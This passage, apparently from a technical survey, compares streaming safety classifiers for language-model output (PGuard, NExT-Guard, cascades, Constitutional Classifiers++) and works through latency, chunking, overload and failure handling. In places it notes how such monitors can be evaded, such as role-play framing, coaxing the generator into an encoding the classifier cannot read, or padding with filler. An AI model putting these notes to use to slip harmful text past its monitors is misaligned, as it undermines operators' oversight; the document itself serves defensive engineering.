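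In a separate test on a fully loaded processor, the GRU version added 3.6% to the cost of serving text, while running a second large model as an external classifier raised the cost to as much as 2.7 times the original. One drawback of PGuard is that it raises more false alarms. Its versions flagged 2.32% to 2.80% of responses in harmless everyday traffic, compared with 1.03% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. All of these comparisons come from PGuard's developers.

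### NExT-Guard and Kelp

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, do without token labels. They start from an existing classifier for complete responses and argue that it must already register harm while reading, or it couldn't reach a verdict at the end. To find those signals they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal states into many separate features, few of them active at once. They compare each feature's activity on safe and unsafe samples:

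s_j = (mean on unsafe − mean on safe) ÷ (sum of the two standard deviations)

The detector uses the 32 or so features with the highest s_j. At each token, it multiplies each feature's activity by its s_j, adds the results, and stops the answer if the total exceeds a threshold.

Fang and colleagues report that NExT-Guard beats every streaming classifier they tested, by 6.4 F1 points on user requests and 7.3 on responses. Much of the lead may come from running Qwen3Guard in loose mode, since their scores for it are close to those its developers published for that mode. In strict mode, the published scores on the same three sets of requests average about 90, almost level with NExT-Guard's 90.8. On responses, the lead comes almost entirely from one of three test sets.

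*PGuard* reports much weaker results for NExT-Guard, including an average F1 of 63.4 on responses and false alarms on 58.4% of the safe responses in XSTest. The *PGuard* team applied the method to Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, whereas Fang and colleagues used the states of Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, which had already learned to classify harm. That difference could explain the gap. *PGuard* also lists NExT-Guard as native, but the version Fang and colleagues tested is an external classifier because it reads the states of Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen.

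Kelp models risk as a hidden state that changes over the course of the answer. *PGuard* says it learns from labels on whole responses, but Fang and colleagues group it with classifiers that need token labels. In their tests, Kelp averaged 73.2 on responses, slightly below the Streaming Content Monitor's 74.5.

### Cascades

The arrangement mentioned earlier, in which a cheap classifier passes only what it flags to a better one, is called a cascade. If the cheap classifier costs a, the better one costs b and a fraction f of traffic goes on to it, the total is

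cost = a + f × b

Suppose the first classifier adds 2% to the compute used for generation, and the better one would add 100% if it checked all traffic. Sending 10% of traffic to the better classifier brings the total added compute to 12%, and sending 0.2% brings it to 2.2%. The better classifier can be slow, for instance one that writes out its reasoning before each verdict, as long as f, the fraction of traffic sent to it, stays small.

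Anthropic switched to this design between its first and second generations of classifiers. The Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 checked requests with one classifier and scored the output token by token with another. Li and colleagues describe them as typically needing complete outputs, but the Qwen team lists them among token-level systems. Anthropic reported that the classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

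The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026), screens traffic with probes, which are small classifiers run on the model's internal states. According to *PGuard*, the system smooths the probes' scores over a sliding window of tokens and passes flagged traffic to a larger classifier. That classifier reads the request and the answer together, which helps when an answer looks harmless without its question. Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used about one fortieth of the computation of its baseline version of the larger classifier. Google DeepMind's probes for its Gemini models work similarly and forward less than 10% of traffic.

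In a cascade, a better classifier checks only what a classifier that uses less compute has flagged, so it can correct false alarms but not misses. If each catches 95% of the harm that reaches it, together they catch about 90%. *PGuard* paired its system with YuFeng-XGuard, an external classifier that reasons before answering. On harmless instructions, PGuard alone flagged 0.215% of responses, and the second check reduced that to 0.056%, or 16 responses. On responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules, the pair caught 86.36% of the harm, the same as PGuard alone. That percentage is possible with as few as 22 harmful responses, so it is a rough estimate.

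### External or native?

The table compares the kinds of classifier by what an operator needs to run them.

| | External, rereads the prefix | External, keeps state | Native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | SentGuard, Qwen3Guard-Gen | Qwen3Guard-Stream, Streaming Content Monitor, HaloGuard 2.0 | PGuard, the probes in Constitutional Classifiers++ |
| Needs the generator's internal states | no | no | yes |
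| When the generator changes | test again | test again | train again |
| Can run as a separate process | yes, and any copy can take any call | yes, with one copy per answer | no, in the designs described here |

Many operators rent a model through an API and receive its text but not its internal states, so they can build only external classifiers. The model's provider can build either native or external classifiers.

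A native classifier also works with only one generator. *PGuard* must have its layers chosen again and be retrained for every new model, even a closely related one. A provider would have to repeat this with each model update and delay the release until the classifier was ready. An external classifier can stay in place, though its error rates may change with the new model's style.

A smaller problem for external classifiers that keep state is that later text can change an earlier token. This can happen when the generator and classifier divide text into tokens differently, so the service has to divide it again for the classifier. For example, "pad" may be one token until "lock" arrives and the two become "padlock". The classifier must then discard its state for "pad" and recompute it, unless it waits for each word to be complete before processing it.

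PGuard relies only on the generator's states, and its developers warn that role-play or a fictional frame might produce harmful text without a clear signal in the layers it reads. A separate model with different training is less likely to fail on the same text. But it reads only the text, so a user might evade it by persuading the generator to answer in a code that the classifier can't read. A native classifier may still detect the harm, because the generator has to represent the meaning in order to write the answer. In a cascade, a native screen and an external check aren't fully independent, because the external model reads only what the native one flags.

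Running the scorer separately lets an operator restart it, replace it or give it more machines without affecting the generator. PGuard doesn't allow this because its scorer shares the generator's pass, although an operator could in principle copy the internal states to another machine and score them there. Copying three layers of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes each, would mean sending about 24 kilobytes per token. At 80 tokens a second, that is about two megabytes a second for each answer, which is manageable for one reader but a heavy load for thousands.

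In return, a native classifier removes most of the lag. The same pass scores a token and predicts the next one, so when the classifier scores every token, the marker can stay one token behind the generator. When it scores every tenth token (p = 10), a token waits for at most nine more before its score arrives, or about 113 ms at that speed.

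## How much delay does checking before release add?

When an external classifier scores text in chunks, the delay depends on the generation speed g (tokens per second), the chunk size c (tokens) and the time s that each classifier call takes (seconds).

### Filling and scoring a chunk

The model finishes chunk i at time i × c ÷ g, counted from when it begins its first token. The scorer starts on that chunk once the chunk is complete and the previous call has ended. If R_i is the moment the service releases chunk i, then

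R_i = max(i × c ÷ g, R_(i−1)) + s, with R_0 = 0

In the padlock trace, c is 10, g is 80 and s is 0.036. Chunk 2 is complete at 250 ms and the scorer has been free since 161 ms, so R_2 is 250 + 36 = 286 ms, as in the trace.

If a call takes no longer than a chunk takes to write (s ≤ c ÷ g), the scorer is always free when the next chunk is ready, and the formula shrinks to R_i = i × c ÷ g + s. The model writes its first token at 1 ÷ g and the user sees it at c ÷ g + s. That gives two delays:

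- first token: (c − 1) ÷ g + s
- last token of the response: s

The first token of each chunk waits longest because the chunk must fill before the call starts, while the last token waits only for the call. The table gives the delay to the first visible token, assuming every call takes 36 ms regardless of chunk size.

| Chunk size | 20 tokens a second | 80 tokens a second | 320 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
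| 10 tokens | 0.49 s | 0.15 s | 0.06 s |
| 50 tokens | 2.49 s | 0.65 s | 0.19 s |
| 200 tokens | 9.99 s | 2.52 s | 0.66 s |

Most of the delay comes from filling the chunk. With 200-token chunks at 80 tokens a second, the call accounts for 36 ms of 2.5 seconds, so a faster classifier would make no visible difference. (An answer shorter than one chunk waits until the model has finished it.)

With a slow classifier, the call time limits how small the chunks can be. One copy of the scorer needs chunks of at least g × s tokens to keep up. If a call took 300 ms, that would be 24 tokens at 80 tokens a second, and the first token would be 0.59 seconds late. The delay is about twice the call time at other speeds too, because the smallest chunk that lets the scorer keep up takes as long to fill as to score. Shortening the call therefore reduces both the filling time and the scoring time, provided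 the operator also shrinks the chunks.

NVIDIA gives conflicting accounts of how NeMo Guardrails streams text when it releases it before checking. According to the configuration guide, the toolkit still fills a chunk before sending it. According to NVIDIA's article on streaming, the user receives tokens as the model generates them while the toolkit collects a copy to check, which would add almost no delay. A developer can find out which account is correct by timing the first token.

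### SentGuard's latency replay

Yu and colleagues used the replay mentioned earlier, with 16 chunks of about ten tokens and calls of 36 ms, to estimate how much time SentGuard adds to a response that it doesn't stop. They tried speeds from 20 to 320 tokens a second and three ways to schedule the calls:

| Schedule | Added at 20 to 160 tokens a second | Added at 320 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
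| One call after the whole answer | 36 ms | 36 ms |
| Model pauses during every call | 576 ms | 576 ms |
| Model writes the next chunk during the call | 36 ms | 102.5 ms |

The 576 ms is the total for 16 calls of 36 ms each. If the calls run while the model is still writing, only the last one adds time, as long as each chunk takes longer to write than to score. At 160 tokens a second, a ten-token chunk takes 62.5 ms to write, compared with 36 ms to score.

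At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes only 31.25 ms, so the scorer loses 4.75 ms on every chunk after the first. For an answer of N chunks, the formula then gives a delay at the end of

s + (N − 1) × (s − c ÷ g) = 36 + 15 × 4.75 = 107 ms

The published figure of 102.5 ms matches 14 losses instead of 15. The gap is too small to matter for an answer this short, but the loss keeps growing in longer answers, which the next section covers.

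All these figures measure delay at the end of the response. By that measure, one call after the whole answer looks as good as overlapped calls, but the user sees nothing until the model has finished. At 20 tokens a second, the first visible token would be eight seconds late with a single final call and 0.49 seconds late with overlapped calls. Yu and colleagues mention the wait for the first verified chunk in their introduction but leave it out of their latency results.

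The replay is also only a simulation, and on a live service chunk lengths vary as well as call times. Suppose a chunk of two tokens follows one of ten at 80 tokens a second. The model finishes the short chunk at 150 ms, but the scorer is busy with the first chunk until 161 ms. The service therefore releases the short chunk at 197 ms, a delay of 47 ms instead of 36. If the next chunk has ten tokens, the scorer catches up and the delay returns to 36 ms, so an occasional short chunk adds little delay.

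### How fast do people read?

Most models write faster than people read, so after the first chunk the reader usually still has text to read while the service checks more. *Andes* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system for scheduling streamed answers, puts average reading speed at 4.8 tokens a second and listening speed at 3.3. At that reading speed, ten tokens take about two seconds to read, while a model writing 80 tokens a second produces the next ten in an eighth of a second.

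The surplus of unread text also hides slow calls, but less well near the start. A reader who has only the first ten tokens would notice a three-second pause before the second chunk. By the tenth chunk, the reader has more than 15 seconds of unread text and would not notice an isolated three-second call.

People want text to appear faster than the average reading speed, though. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) showed 297 people text from an imagined writing assistant at speeds of 160, 600 and 6,000 words a minute. Participants found 600 words a minute (about 13 tokens a second) the most comfortable and rated the text highest at that speed, which is well above the 200 to 400 words a minute that the paper gives for good readers.

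Xiao and Yang (2025), in *Streaming, Fast and Slow*, let people adjust the speed of streamed text until it felt right. They estimated that 99% of readers would find 21.2 words a second fast enough for a bedtime story and 12 words a second fast enough for a passage on economics. These speeds are about 28 and 16 tokens a second, so a model writing 20 tokens a second would be slightly too slow for some readers of easy text, and one writing 80 would be fast enough for nearly everyone. The true figures may be higher, because Xiao and Yang excluded participants who asked for more speed every time, on the assumption that they weren't paying attention.

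They also leave out uses such as code generation, where people often wait for the finished output. These users care less about the delay before the first token than about the delay at the end, which is only s if the scorer keeps up.

### Does the first wait matter?

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) summarises rough thresholds from older research on computer response times. A response feels immediate within 0.1 seconds, users keep their train of thought for up to one second, and their attention drifts after ten. Ten-token chunks keep the delay under one second even at 20 tokens a second. A 200-token chunk exceeds the one-second limit at 80 tokens a second and nearly reaches the ten-second limit at 20. The wait for the model to start adds to these delays.

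The same experiment suggests that people judge chatbots less strictly than the thresholds imply. In it, 240 participants did writing and advice tasks with an assistant whose first token appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The server created these waits by holding the model's output in a buffer, much as a safety check would, and then streamed the text at 25 tokens a second in every group. Participants who waited two seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer. The length of the wait did not change how participants used the assistant. Many thought the assistant was deliberating during the longer waits, though some became frustrated or doubted the system's reliability.

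These participants had study tasks to finish, and people who are free to leave may react differently. *Worth the Wait?* examined 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. Doubling the time to a complete answer lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23.1%. Nearly all of the loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations, where median waits were 55 seconds or more. At that rate, a check that adds 36 ms to the end of a 20-second answer would have no measurable effect on follow-up questions.

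The study's second source is 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a free service. The median reply took six seconds, and most of the fall in continued use occurred between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth. A small delay may therefore reduce continued use more on a service that is usually quick. Both results rely on natural variation in speed, and users may stop asking because they have their answer.

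Engineers need a single score for such waits if a program is to trade them off automatically. Liu and colleagues compare when a person could ideally read each token with when they actually can:

QoE = 1 − S_delay ÷ S_whole

QoE, or quality of experience, ranges from 0 for a stream that never arrives to 1 for a stream with no delay. S_delay is the sum of how late the reader gets to each token. S_whole is the sum, over all tokens, of the time from when the reader should have reached the token to when they actually finish the answer.

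The table applies this measure to a checked answer of 400 tokens. It assumes a reading speed of 4.8 tokens a second, calls that take 36 ms each, and a model whose first token is ready after half a second. The ideal reader starts after 1.3 seconds, the target that Liu and colleagues use in one test.

| Policy | Speed (tokens a second) | First text visible | QoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every 10 tokens | 80 | 0.65 s | 1.00 |
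| Check every 200 tokens | 80 | 3.02 s | 0.96 |
| Hold the whole answer | 80 | 5.52 s | 0.91 |
| Check every 10 tokens | 20 | 0.99 s | 1.00 |
| Check every 200 tokens | 20 | 10.49 s | 0.82 |
| Hold the whole answer | 20 | 20.49 s | 0.68 |

Small chunks don't lower the score on this measure, but it seems too lenient towards long waits. Reading 400 tokens takes 83 seconds, and the formula spreads the initial delay over that period, so a response that follows more than 20 seconds of blank screen still scores 0.68. *TokenFlow* (2025), which describes another scheduling system, counts the wait for the first token and later stalls separately, so an operator can give the first wait more weight.

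### Bursts and smoothing

Checked text arrives in bursts. At 80 tokens a second, ten-token chunks update the screen eight times a second and the text seems to flow, while 200-token chunks add a long paragraph every two and a half seconds.

The best evidence on how readers react comes from an extreme case, in which the whole answer appears at once. compar:IA sometimes replayed stored answers. These replays were supposed to imitate streaming, but a server flaw shortened the pauses, so the median replay finished in 0.3 seconds. *Worth the Wait?* compared 265 texts that had been both streamed and replayed. The texts won 57% of their decisive votes when streamed and 29% when replayed, and voters more often called the replayed versions superficial or incorrect.

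Part of this gap came from the contrast with a second answer still appearing beside the replay. When both answers were replays, the loss in thumbs-up ratings was about half as large. An ordinary chatbot shows one answer at a time, so the smaller effect is the better guide. It applies most directly to services that hold the whole answer before displaying it all at once. Chunks of 50 or 200 tokens fall between that and a smooth stream. *Eloquent* (2024), a paper on sending tokens over unreliable networks, leaves open whether readers prefer one long stall to many short ones.

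Smoothing removes the bursts by showing each chunk gradually. If the releaser spreads a chunk over the time the model took to write it, every token is late by the same amount:

(c − 1) ÷ g + s

The stream then looks exactly like an unchecked one that started later, so the end of the response is delayed as much as the beginning. For ten-token chunks at 80 tokens a second, the final delay rises from 36 ms to 149 ms. For 200-token chunks, it rises to 2.5 seconds, although few readers would have reached the end by then.

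Many chat programs go further and slow the text to a comfortable pace. According to *Eloquent*, Google's Bard chatbot kept a buffer on the user's device and released text at reading speed. Andes has a similar component called a token pacer. The AI SDK smoothing function mentioned earlier for Azure's bursts sends text one word at a time.

Pacing on the server can also give the classifier more time. Suppose the service releases the first chunk of a 160-token answer at 161 ms and then shows 13 tokens a second. The model takes two seconds to generate the answer, and a check of the complete text could finish at 2,036 ms. By then the user has seen about 25 tokens, and the service can still withhold the other 135. But the answer takes 12 seconds to appear instead of two, which would annoy anyone who wants to skim it or copy code. Pacing on the user's device doesn't provide this protection, because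 the text has already left the server.

The delay also depends on whether the operator slows the display or the model. Xiao and Yang propose streaming difficult passages more slowly to free computing power for other users, and estimate savings of up to 16.8%. But if the model slows from 80 to 16 tokens a second, a ten-token chunk takes 625 ms to fill, and the first token is 0.6 seconds late instead of 0.15. Andes avoids this problem by letting the model generate text ahead of the reader at full speed, then pausing it once the reader has enough.

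### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and some services hide it from the user. Tan and colleagues chose their 20-second condition partly because such models can take that long to start answering. Waiting another 0.15 seconds for the first checked chunk adds less than 1% to a 20-second delay.

The scorer can check the model's reasoning while the user waits for the answer. If it keeps up, only the latest chunk is left to check when the answer begins. Some services, such as compar:IA, display the reasoning in a panel above the answer. They have to check it before release, like any other text, so the first delay falls on the first words of the reasoning.

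Holding the whole answer until it has been checked is harder to justify with reasoning models, because the user has already waited for the reasoning and then has to wait again while the model writes the answer.

### Speech

Listeners take in words more slowly than readers, and they can't skim. At 3.3 tokens a second, a 160-token answer takes 48 seconds to speak, while a model generating 80 tokens a second finishes it in two. If a service starts speaking the first ten tokens as soon as they pass the check, it can check the complete text by the time the listener has heard about six of them. This estimate leaves out the time needed to produce the sound.

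A voice assistant can therefore give nearly the same guarantee as holding back the whole answer, without making the user wait. This works only if the service sends the audio at speaking pace, because a finished recording would reach the user's device all at once.

Some models produce audio directly instead of writing text first. Yu and colleagues tested SentGuard only on text, and they note that harmful content in audio may unfold without clear sentence boundaries. A service for such models would need a way to divide the output into chunks without relying on those boundaries.

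### Delays on live services

Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann (2025), in *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat*, measured how long users of a chat window wait. Automated browsers sent requests to GPT-5.1, through both OpenAI and Azure, and to a DeepSeek model. With streaming, the median time until the first characters appeared ranged from 0.55 to 2.04 seconds across conditions. Without streaming, it ranged from 1.29 to 3.09 seconds.

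In the worst streaming condition, one reply in 20 took more than 20 seconds to show its first characters. An extra 0.15 seconds for a ten-token check would be hard to detect amid this much variation, but an extra 2.5 seconds for a 200-token chunk would more than double the typical wait. The benchmark doesn't separate the time spent on safety filters from the rest, so it can't show how much delay Azure's buffering adds.

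Complete replies took 12.5 to 16.1 seconds to appear, mostly because the chat window reveals one character every 20 ms, or 50 a second. This is close to the speed participants preferred in the study by Zhou and colleagues. The model produced text faster than the window displayed it, so the display would have hidden most delays after the first chunk.

Busy servers make the first wait longer because requests queue and tokens arrive more slowly. Liu and colleagues replayed an hour of real requests on a server with eight graphics processors. The first token took 10.4 seconds on average because of queues during busy periods. Each user then received 11.2 tokens a second, and at that speed a ten-token chunk would add another 0.84 seconds. Much of that extra delay would come from the chunk filling more slowly, even if the classifier had spare capacity.

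Reports about Azure's default filter describe much larger delays. In a June forum thread, *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk* (2024), a developer logged an 18-second gap between the first and second messages of a stream. The third message followed two milliseconds later, and the rest of the answer came right after it. After switching to the asynchronous filter, the developer wrote that responses came at "lightning speed".

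The first message had a creation time of zero, so it may have contained only the verdict on the prompt. If the whole answer fitted into one buffer, the 18-second gap would mostly be the time the model took to write it, not the time the filter took to read it. This pattern fits the formula for a very large chunk, but one log isn't enough to rule out a slow filter or a busy server.

Text can also arrive in bursts without any such filter. Another user in the thread posted timings for a reply that apparently came from OpenAI's own service. Eleven pieces arrived within 0.03 seconds, followed by a pause three times as long.

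### Starting with small chunks

An operator can shorten the first wait by starting with small chunks and increasing their size. The service might check the first 10 tokens, then 20, 40, 80 and 160, and continue with chunks of 200. At 80 tokens a second, the first token would be 0.15 seconds late, compared with 2.52 seconds if every chunk had 200 tokens. A 1,000-token answer would need nine calls, compared with five for 200-token chunks and 100 for ten-token chunks.

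The chunks can grow quickly without making the reader wait. Someone who reads r tokens a second needs c_i ÷ r seconds for chunk i, while the model needs c_(i+1) ÷ g seconds to write the next one. The reader never runs out of text as long as

c_(i+1) ÷ c_i ≤ g ÷ r

If every call to the scorer takes the same time and the scorer keeps up, each chunk can be longer than the one before without making the reader wait. When the model writes 80 tokens a second and the person reads 13, each chunk can be six times as long as the previous one. Chunks can double in length whenever the model writes at least twice as fast as the person reads.

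A simpler rule is to send the scorer all the accumulated text each time it becomes free. The first call then covers a single token, which appears only 36 ms late. During that call, the model generates about three more tokens, which form the next chunk. If calls become slower, the chunks grow automatically. But the scorer runs continuously, so a 160-token answer would take about 55 calls instead of 16.

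The classifier has less context when it checks early chunks, so it is more likely to clear the first half of a harmful passage. At its second check, it would have at most 30 tokens, compared with 250 under NeMo's usual settings.

Large chunks later in the answer can also waste tokens. If the model starts writing harmful instructions at the beginning of a 200-token chunk, the scorer won't check them for two and a half seconds. The user sees none of that text, but the operator pays for tokens that the service will discard.

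For some checks, a small first chunk does not reduce the delay. For example, the first ten tokens rarely contain a claim that a fact check could test. If the operator requires the fact check to pass before release, the text is held until it finishes, even if the other classifiers finish sooner. To show text early, the operator would have to run the fact check after release and run only the harm classifier before it.

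## What happens when the classifier falls behind or fails?

Most of the delays calculated so far assume that the classifier keeps pace with the model and always returns a verdict. On a live service, the classifier may fall behind, leaving a growing amount of text unscored, or fail and return no verdict. The operator therefore has to decide in advance what the service does with unchecked text.

### Slow calls and overload

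One slow call causes only a short delay. In the padlock trace, the model writes 80 tokens a second, and SentGuard can score about 278 (ten every 36 ms). If one call takes a full second, 80 tokens build up in the buffer. SentGuard then scores tokens faster than the model adds them, so it catches up in about 0.4 seconds.

Sustained overload is different because the model writes faster than the scorer reads for as long as the answer lasts. If the model writes g tokens a second and the scorer reads v, then after t seconds

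lag = (g − v) × t

A classifier can fall behind when the model generates text very fast. At 320 tokens a second, for example, SentGuard lost a little time on every chunk. A classifier can also fall behind when it has to check too many answers at once. Each answer in the padlock trace keeps a copy of SentGuard busy for 36 ms out of every 125 ms. If the copy handles calls one at a time, it can serve three such answers, which keep it busy 86% of the time, but not four, which would need 115%.

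Waits get longer well before the scorer reaches 100%, because calls from different answers collide. In the textbook model of a queue, where calls arrive at random and vary widely in length, the average time from sending a call to receiving its verdict is

s ÷ (1 − load)

where s is the average call time and load is the share of time the scorer is busy. With 36 ms calls, the average is 72 ms at 50% load, 265 ms at 86% and 720 ms at 95%.

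### HaloGuard 2.0's two speeds

A classifier's speed is easy to misjudge because its average time per token can be much shorter than the time it takes to complete a step. Lenin and colleagues timed HaloGuard 2.0 on an idle H100, a graphics processor for data centres. At each step, the classifier processes one new token from every answer it is checking. A step took 22.2 ms with one answer and 23.7 ms with 64. Divided across 64 tokens, 23.7 ms averages 0.37 ms per token, or 2,705 tokens a second for the whole processor.

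That average makes the guard look much faster than any model it might follow. But each answer advances by only one token per step, so the guard scores each answer at 1 ÷ 0.0237, or about 42 tokens a second. Similarly, if a ferry takes 24 minutes to carry 64 cars, every driver spends 24 minutes on board, even though the ferry moves one car every 22.5 seconds on average.

An operator who planned with the average could assign 33 answers at 80 tokens a second to one processor, because their combined 2,640 tokens a second is within the processor's total, but checking would fall behind on all 33. Checking would fall behind even on a single answer with the processor to itself, because a step would still take 22.2 ms and the model writes a token every 12.5 ms.

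The table shows what happens to a 500-token answer when the guard is following 64 answers.

| Model's speed (tokens a second) | Model finishes | Scoring finishes | Tokens unscored when the model finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12.5 s | 12.5 s | 1 |
| 80 | 6.3 s | 11.9 s | 236 |
| 160 | 3.1 s | 11.9 s | 368 |

If the model generates 80 tokens a second, the guard needs another 5.6 seconds to finish after the model does. The lag grows steadily because each guard step takes about the same time however long the answer gets. Lenin and colleagues measured step times of 22.6, 22.2 and 22.8 ms after 128, 512 and 1,024 response tokens.

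If the service checks text before release, the user in this example receives 42 tokens a second. That is about three times the speed that participants in the reading study found most comfortable, so someone reading along would not notice the slowdown, but someone waiting for a finished piece of code would wait 5.6 seconds longer. If the service releases text before checking it, the 236 unscored tokens are already on the screen.

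Lenin and colleagues advise operators who can't accept any leak under their most severe policies to hold back a short buffer of text. But a fixed-length buffer isn't enough when the guard lags. At 80 tokens a second, the lag passes 20 tokens after about half a second, and a service that always holds back exactly 20 tokens then starts sending unscored text. A release marker avoids this because the buffer grows with the lag.

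The guard could probably run faster. When it checks one answer, most of each step goes to launching operations on the graphics processor rather than to arithmetic, so checking 64 answers together takes only 6.7% longer. Recording the operations and replaying them, as PGuard does, would remove much of this overhead. Lenin and colleagues expect this to speed up single answers substantially, but they didn't apply it.

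The guard could also read several tokens of the same answer in one step, as it does with the request. If it read two tokens in 23.7 ms, it would process 84 a second, just enough to keep up with a model writing 80. Nobody has published a measurement of this for HaloGuard 2.0, and the layers that carry state from one token to the next might slow such a step.

Very long answers add work for the classifier. The guard was trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, so Lenin and colleagues score longer ones in two windows, one from the start and one reaching back from the end. This is meant to stop an attacker from hiding harmful text behind filler. The end of a streamed answer keeps moving, so a live service would probably have to restart the later window from time to time and reread some of the text.

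### Scoring all the waiting text at once

Reading several tokens per step resembles the earlier rule of sending the scorer all the waiting text each time it becomes free. That rule limits the lag if no call takes longer than s seconds. A token that arrives just after a call starts waits less than s seconds for that call to end. The next call starts immediately, includes the token and ends within another s seconds. The token therefore waits less than 2s seconds in total, however fast the model writes. If calls take at most 300 ms, the wait stays under 0.6 seconds, and at 80 tokens a second the lag stays under 48 tokens.

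Longer text usually takes longer to score, however, so the call time may not stay below a fixed s. Suppose a call takes a fixed time a, plus b for each new token. During a call of length s the model writes g × s tokens, which the next call has to cover. Call times then settle where

s = a + b × g × s, or s = a ÷ (1 − b × g)

Suppose each call scores all the waiting tokens and takes a fixed time a plus a time b per token, while the model generates tokens at rate g. With a = 20 ms, b = 1 ms and g = 80 tokens a second, call times settle at about 22 ms. As b × g approaches 1, they settle at longer and longer values, and at 1 they keep growing. Scoring all the waiting tokens together therefore saves the fixed time that more frequent calls would add, but the scorer still falls behind if it takes longer to score a token than the model takes to generate one.

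A backlog also makes classifiers like SentGuard less accurate, because they return one score per call. If 100 tokens are waiting, a harmful sentence in the middle isn't scored separately, and a flag discards the harmless text around it too. A classifier that scores every token still scores each one in the backlog.

An operator can instead choose a longer interval between checks from the start. At 320 tokens a second, SentGuard would keep up with 20-token chunks, which take 62.5 ms to generate. When each answer streams at 80 tokens a second, chunks of that length also let one copy of SentGuard follow six answers at once, twice as many as before.

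Scoring less often doesn't help every classifier. PGuard can skip nine out of ten classifications because the generator has already done the compute-heavy processing of the text. HaloGuard 2.0 has to pass every token through 24 layers whether or not it computes a score, so skipping a score saves only the small final layer that does the classification.

### More capacity or less work

When too many answers share a classifier, operators can run more copies of it. A single answer can also use several copies at once. OneTrust's *Streaming Classification* describes a component that divides streamed text into chunks and classifies them in parallel with a pool of threads. This increases the number of chunks scored per second but does not shorten any individual call.

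HaloGuard 2.0 has to score each answer's tokens in order, so with a second H100 the operator could score twice as many answers at once, but each still at about 42 tokens a second.

Another way to reduce the load is to screen text first with a classifier that needs less compute, and send only what it flags to the main classifier. *Stop Early, Spend Less* (Shu, Li and Xue, 2026) proposes probes on the generator's hidden states as a practical way to moderate streams, and such probes could serve as this first stage. The load on the second stage then depends on how much text the first one flags, which can change quickly. If the operator has sized the second stage for 2% of traffic and a wave of jailbreak attempts raises the flagged share to 10%, the second stage receives five times its planned load.

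If none of this is enough, the service has to accept fewer requests. It can queue new ones or turn them away with a message to try again later. This is unpleasant for the people it turns away, but it lets answers already in progress continue, and a request that hasn't started uses no GPU memory.

Even a very lightweight filter needs a limit on how many answers run at once. The pattern filter in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* limits its memory for each answer, but total memory use grows with the number of answers, and Frost leaves it to the operator to limit that number.

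### Pausing the model

The service can also slow the model to the scorer's pace. It gives the buffer a maximum size of B tokens and adds one line to the generator's loop in the earlier pseudocode:

```
wait until generated - marker < B
```

When the buffer is full, the model pauses until the scorer has cleared some text. Engineers call this backpressure because a slow process holds back a faster one upstream.

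The buffer limit must be at least one chunk. If it is smaller, the scorer waits for a full chunk while the generator waits for space, and the answer never continues. To avoid pauses in normal operation, the buffer also needs room for the text the model writes during a call, which makes the minimum about c + g × s, or 13 tokens in the padlock trace.

Suppose the operator of HaloGuard 2.0 limits the buffer to 100 tokens for a model that generates 80 tokens a second. The buffer fills after 2.6 seconds, and from then on the model can generate text only as fast as the guard checks it. The limit doesn't delay the answer for the user, because the guard was already slower than the model and always has text to check.

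The limit does reduce waste. The guard reaches token 200 after 4.7 seconds, by which time an unrestricted model has written 379 tokens. If the guard flags token 200, the service has to discard about 180 tokens without the limit and about 100 with it.

Backpressure requires a program that can pause the model it runs. In NVIDIA's *LLM Streaming*, a design document for such a program, the model and the consumer of its text run on separate threads joined by a channel. The consumer can wait for text with a time limit, or cancel the answer. Cancelling is relatively simple, but for backpressure the model also has to stop when the channel is full and later resume from the same point. Operators who rent a model through an API usually can't pause it. If they read the stream slowly, the model keeps generating, the unread text piles up, and they pay for all of it.

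### What a paused answer costs

A paused answer uses no computation, but it takes up memory. The model's cache of results for earlier tokens stays on the graphics processor. For each token, every layer stores two sets of numbers, known as keys and values, divided among several heads:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Meta's Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each storing keys and values for eight heads of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, each token takes 131,072 bytes, so a request of 1,500 tokens with an answer of 500 takes about 262 megabytes. A processor with 60 gigabytes free after loading the model has room for roughly 230 such conversations. A paused conversation still takes up its memory while producing no tokens. The unscored text takes much less memory, about one kilobyte for the 236 tokens in the earlier example.

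The serving program can free the memory and rebuild the cache later. Serving programs already do this when memory runs short. vLLM, one of the most widely used, preempts requests, normally starting with the newest. It drops their caches, returns the requests to the queue and recomputes the caches when there is space. Earlier versions could also copy a cache to the computer's main memory and back.

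For the 2,000 tokens above, recomputing takes roughly 32 trillion arithmetic operations, perhaps a tenth of a second on an H100. That is reasonable for a pause of several seconds but wasteful for one of 50 ms, and the service must repeat the work after every pause. A service that frees memory during pauses should therefore let the buffer drain well below its limit, say to 50 tokens out of 100, before the model resumes.

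Pausing the model may use more resources than it saves. In the HaloGuard example, the limit of 100 tokens keeps every answer in the processor's memory for 9.5 seconds instead of 6.3. It avoids generating about 80 tokens each time the service stops an answer, which averages less than one token per answer if the service stops one in a hundred. When the lag is moderate and flags are rare, letting the model finish and holding the text until it has been checked is probably more efficient. The limit matters more when the classifier fails altogether, because it then stops the model from writing thousands of tokens that the service can't release.

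### Timeouts and retries

A classifier can crash, lose its network connection or take too long. The service often can't tell these cases apart, so it sets a timeout and treats any call that exceeds it as failed. The service can allow a longer timeout later in an answer, when the user still has unread text on the screen.

Retries work well for random failures. If 1% of calls fail, an answer that needs 16 calls has a 15% chance of at least one failure. With one retry per call, the chance falls to 0.16%, provided the failures are independent.

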